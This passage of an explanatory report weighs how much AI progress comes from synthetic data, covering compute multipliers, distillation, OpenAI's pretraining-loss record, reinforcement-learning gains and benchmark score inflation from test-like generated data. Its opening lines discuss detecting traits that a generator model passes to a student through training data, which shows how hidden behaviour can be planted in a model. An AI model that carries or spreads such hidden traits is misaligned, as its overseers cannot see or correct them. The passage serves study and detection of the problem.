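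Testing the student can reveal a trait however it got there, and a control student trained on clean data helps show which behaviour came from the generator. But the test has to include the conditions that bring the trait out. The wolf preference that Nief and colleagues measured nearly vanished without the system message from training, and a test with only men's names would have missed the French habit.

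## How much of AI progress comes from synthetic data

Nobody has measured how much of AI's progress comes from synthetic data. Analysts have estimated the contributions of computation, methods and data, but their "data" category also includes filtered web pages and the work of paid experts. The case for a large contribution is strongest in mathematics and coding, where models learn from their own checked attempts. It is much weaker for pretraining at the leading companies, which publish few comparisons.

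### Computation, methods and data

An essay published by Epoch AI defines software progress as needing less training computation to reach the same level of ability, whether through better algorithms or better data. The usual measure is the compute multiplier:

m = C_old / C_new

C_old is the computation the old approach needs to reach a given score, and C_new is the computation the new approach needs to reach the same score. If the old approach takes 8 × 10^20 operations to score 60% on a test and the new one takes 2 × 10^20, the multiplier is 4.

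Suppose the developer also increases the computation tenfold. The new model should then perform as well as the old approach would have with 40 times the original computation. Because the fourfold gain from the better approach and the tenfold increase in computation multiply, analysts compare their logarithms. The better approach contributed log 4 / log 40, or about 38% of the progress, and the extra computation contributed the rest.

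This calculation assumes the multiplier is the same at every scale, which is often untrue. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A developer who switched to the Transformer and then only bought more chips would seem to be making software progress every year.

Synthetic data is especially hard to place in this scheme because making it takes computation. In reinforcement learning, a developer uses computation to generate attempts, applies a method to score them, and trains the model on the scored attempts. An analyst could reasonably credit the resulting improvement to either computation or data.

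### A direct comparison of data and methods

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that compared the value of newer data and newer methods. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and each includes the network's design, its starting parameters and the procedure for adjusting them. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses more sophisticated filtering.

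The training runs used between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. At each compute budget, the researchers looked for the best balance between model size and the amount of text. The models had trained on different text, so comparing their losses would have been unfair. The researchers instead compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10^19 operations, newer data had a compute multiplier of 12.0 and newer recipes had one of 3.7. In a direct comparison of the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data, the combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Independent gains would have multiplied to about 44, so the two seem to overlap when measured in compute, although their effects on test scores mostly added up.

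The gains from the new data and the new recipe overlap, so data's share of the total depends on which is added first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 starting point, the new recipe adds only about a 1.25-fold gain after the new data, while the new data adds about a 4-fold gain after the new recipe. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about nine tenths of the total gain if it is added first and about half if it is added second.

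The result also depends on the tests used. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because The Pile's specialised material did little to help on tests written in ordinary English prose. The collections might have ranked differently on a test of legal reasoning.

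These models were very small. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more text than that, so the experiment mainly measured data quality and could not show the value of more data. The researchers expect quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also argue that recent model research's main achievement was making much larger training runs possible, which an experiment at this scale cannot measure.

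The researchers did not test synthetic data. Most of their collections were different selections from the same archive of web pages. They found that better data can save a great deal of computation without any generated text, so evidence that data drives progress does not by itself show that synthetic data does.

### Competing accounts of software progress

The Epoch AI essay reports estimates that software progress makes pretraining between about 1.1 and 300 times more efficient each year. The author's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The author finds it hard to believe that changes in network design and training algorithms could account for that.

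The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers have moved from mostly uncurated web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they want a model to do. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. However, Qwen3 also trained on much more text, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better data from the effects of more data and more computation.

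Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, but has two reservations. Some of the studies behind the estimates found very fast progress even though they tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Gains from combining a new design with larger scale could also explain part of the total. The essay concludes that both data and scale matter, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

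Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the prospects for AI, gives a different breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 10, not counting the Transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data. He treats longer context windows, hardware-specific optimisation and better data as separate categories. Another category covers changes such as reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which are hard to express as a saving in computation because they let models do new things.

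Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 |
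| Better data | 8 |

Byrnes chose these factors to be plausible and to multiply to 600, rather than measuring them. If they are right, data accounts for about a third of the saving on a logarithmic scale, or 45% excluding hardware. But the factor of 8 reflects better selection of human writing, since nanochat's training text, like that in the September experiment, consists of selected web pages.

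Millidge and Byrnes disagree mainly about what counts as data. Millidge includes the problems and environments used in reinforcement learning, because the method could not work without them. Byrnes counts reinforcement learning separately, which leaves a smaller role for data. Both note that companies spend heavily on human experts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. This spending suggests that generated material has not replaced human work, although some of the money may pay experts to build the problems and scoring rules that generated attempts depend on.

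Controlled tests of rewriting address the question more directly, but their multipliers cannot simply be combined with these totals. Kang and colleagues added rewritten pages to unfiltered web text, and BeyondWeb's lead was much smaller against a mixture that already contained rewritten pages. A developer who filters web pages well already has some of the gains from rewriting, so multiplying the savings from rewriting by the September experiment's factor of 12 would count some of the improvement twice.

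### What distillation contributes

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, provides some of the clearest reductions in training computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model distilled from BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's ability with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much computation to train, about a 33-fold reduction.

That figure excludes the computation used to train BERT. If training the teacher takes 100 units of computation and each student takes 3, a developer starting from nothing needs 103 units to produce the first student. Producing twenty students would take 160 units in total, compared with 2,000 for training twenty models the size of the teacher. Distillation therefore saves the most computation when a teacher already exists, as it does for a company making small versions of its best model, or for a rival with access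 to that model's answers.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them. This matters to users, but it mostly gives smaller models abilities that some larger model already had.

Distillation could also help improve the best models. Gwern argued that o1's solutions did this for o3. DeepSeek found that a student model gained far more from DeepSeek-R1's solutions than from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. But R1 was stronger than the student, so the comparison does not show how much a company that already has the strongest model would gain by using it to train a better one.

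Disputes between companies are weaker evidence. In January 2025, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The complaint suggests that OpenAI considers those outputs valuable, and if DeepSeek did train on them, it presumably expected them to help. But the allegation does not establish how much of DeepSeek's performance came from them. Measuring that would require training the same model without them.

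### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released a record that might have revealed a large gain from generated text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should track how well their base models, the models that come out of pretraining, predict unseen text. Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this training produces. The measure is the loss:

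L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the higher the probability it gives to "chocolate", the lower the loss.

OpenAI ran the test on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 40%, using a geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

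METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated how fast the losses fell by fitting two straight lines to the record (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate and would take about one at the later rate.

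OpenAI's loss figures and METR's fitted lines are not evidence that generated data caused the acceleration. Readers cannot separate the effect of generated text from that of a larger model, more human text or a better training method if they have only a date and a loss for each model. Raschka would have liked the losses plotted against training computation, which would at least show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

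gw (2026) offers another, more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, and solving the problem let it apply the accumulated improvements and use the computing power already available for them. Better synthetic data may have been one of the improvements, but the explanation doesn't require it.

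Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though the models were almost three years apart. If o3's synthetic curriculum for GPT-5 had greatly improved pretraining in general, one might expect the loss to have dropped clearly before 2026.

A real benefit might not appear in the chart for several reasons. The curriculum was supposed to teach complex subjects, but the test consists of OpenAI's code. GPT-5.2 may also have reached a similar loss with less computation than GPT-4, and the chart does not show that kind of progress. Finally, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the later losses would look worse than they should. Mowshowitz mentions the tokenization concern and doubts about the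 small test sample.

Loss has been falling faster, but broader measures of ability do not yet show a similar break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use a long answer. If so, a model could get better at predicting each token without improving as much at using thousands of them to solve a problem.

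Anthropic's figures suggest that training computation alone does not explain how capable the best models are. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, each used less than 10^26 operations in training, often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these as totals for a single training run. If so, they may leave out the computation that other models used to generate training data. A strong model trained with relatively little computation could therefore reflect better methods, better human data or a large amount of uncounted computation used to produce synthetic data.

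### Gains after pretraining

The best evidence that generated material matters comes from the training stages that pretraining loss does not measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning.

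If a model's own attempts count as synthetic data, those used to train o3 are probably the largest contribution from synthetic data that outsiders can identify at a leading company. Reinforcement learning would have had nothing to score without them, but OpenAI also had to supply suitable problems, reliable scoring and a great deal of computation. Part of o3's advantage also comes from computation it uses after training, because it can reason at length before it answers.

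*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, meaning they predicted text equally well. Newer models scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. At a fixed loss, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was much the same for loss measured on code, web pages or other text.

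About half the progress in these models would have continued even if their pretraining loss had stopped improving. This figure doesn't measure synthetic data's share. The half that would have continued came from human demonstrations, better training methods and longer reasoning as well as generated data, and some of the other half may have come from generated text in pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading private models.

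The timing of recent progress also suggests this. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, a separate measure, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

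However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists other changes in the same months: heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and the use of reasoning traces. Their effects are hard to separate because developers adopted them together.

Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can score this test, so a lack of checkable answers does not explain the exception. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on working under such tight limits. If so, checkable answers make fast progress possible, but developers still have to train models on the right kind of task.

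One would expect this pattern if training on checked attempts were an important cause of recent progress, but also if developers had paid experts to write many more examples for the tasks they cared about. Timing and subject matter are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### When scores rise more than ability

Part of the apparent benefit of synthetic data may come from practising for the test. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) studies what practitioners call benchmaxxing, which is training on generated examples that closely resemble the questions in a benchmark test without copying them. Developers usually check training data for exact or near duplicates of test questions, so they can miss these examples.

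The researchers measure the effect with an Inflation Score. They compare accuracy on the benchmark with accuracy on a held-out test of the same ability, then calculate how much the added data widens the gap. This can be written as

Inflation = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

where B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out test. The subscript 1 means with the added data, and 0 means without it.

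Suppose a model scores 60% on the benchmark and 58% on the held-out test. After training on generated examples, it scores 75% and 63%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 12, so 10 of the 15 points gained on the benchmark are inflation, and the model's actual improvement is 5 points.

Thankaraj and colleagues found that training a model on generated data resembling a benchmark can inflate its score as much as training on the test questions. To check whether the models had learned more general skills, the researchers rewrote GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as Factory-GSM. The new problems need the same steps to solve but have different settings, so a problem about sharing apples might become one about packing machine parts. Models trained on benchmark-like data did substantially worse on the rewritten problems, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts specific to the original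 test.

Comparing gradients, the adjustments that each example would make to the model's parameters, detected the problem better than comparing the meaning of training examples with that of test questions. It still missed some cases. An audit of 46 open models found patterns similar to those in the controlled experiments.

Such inflation can greatly exaggerate a compute multiplier. Suppose ten times as much computation normally adds 10 points to each test in the example above. The 15-point rise on the benchmark would then imply a multiplier of 10^1.5, or about 32, while the 5-point rise on the held-out test would imply 10^0.5, or about 3. An analyst who looked only at the benchmark would overstate the multiplier tenfold.

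Rewritten web pages can create a milder version of the problem. Many benchmarks and much rewritten text consist of questions and answers, so a model may score higher partly because it was trained on more text in that format. This training is useful if people will ask the model questions in the same way, but the higher score does not mean that the model has more knowledge. Loss on ordinary text, which Kang and colleagues measured, is less affected by this problem, but it leaves out much of what people want from a model.

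### An experiment that would isolate the contribution

To measure the contribution of synthetic data, researchers would have to change it while keeping the rest of the training fixed. They could start with one well-filtered collection of human text and pretrain four versions of the same model:

| Version | Training text | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | The collection, repeated when it runs out | The starting point |
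| Rewritten text | The collection plus rewrites by a model trained only on that collection | The value of rewriting itself |
| Stronger teacher | The collection plus text from a more capable model | The added value of the teacher's knowledge |
| More human text | The collection plus new human text of similar quality | The value of fresh data |

The starting collection has to be well filtered. Otherwise, researchers would credit synthetic data with gains that a developer could get by choosing better pages. The experiment also needs the version with more human text, because adding any sufficiently varied text might improve a model more than repeating the same text. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested bootstrapped pretraining.

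Every version should have the same total computing budget, including the computation used to generate text. If the human-only version needs 6 × 10^22 operations to reach some score, and a version with rewritten text needs 10^22 for training and 2 × 10^21 for generation, the multiplier is 5. Leaving out generation would give 6. For the version with a stronger teacher, researchers should report the result both with and without a share of the computation used to train the teacher. The result with that share would apply to a developer starting from nothing, and the result without it to one who already has the teacher.

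The researchers would then post-train each pretrained model on the same problems in several ways: with solutions written by people, with solutions from a stronger model, and with reinforcement learning on its own attempts. This would show whether the gains from synthetic data in pretraining and post-training can be added. A model pretrained on many generated explanations of algebra may gain less from generated algebra solutions later, in which case adding the two separate gains would overstate the total.

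People who did not make the training data should write the final tests after that data is fixed, so that models don't score well just from practicing for the test. The tests should include ordinary work as well as exam questions. The testers should also report results on rare cases separately, since an average can hide losses there.

Running each of the four versions three times at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations would take about 1.3 × 10^24 operations before post-training, little more than 1% of a single run of 10^26. The larger runs would matter most, because the September experiment stopped at 10^19 and multipliers measured on small models may not hold for large ones. A leading developer could afford this experiment. It would be harder for outsiders, who would also need a teacher model as strong as those the leading developers use internally, and permission to train on its output.
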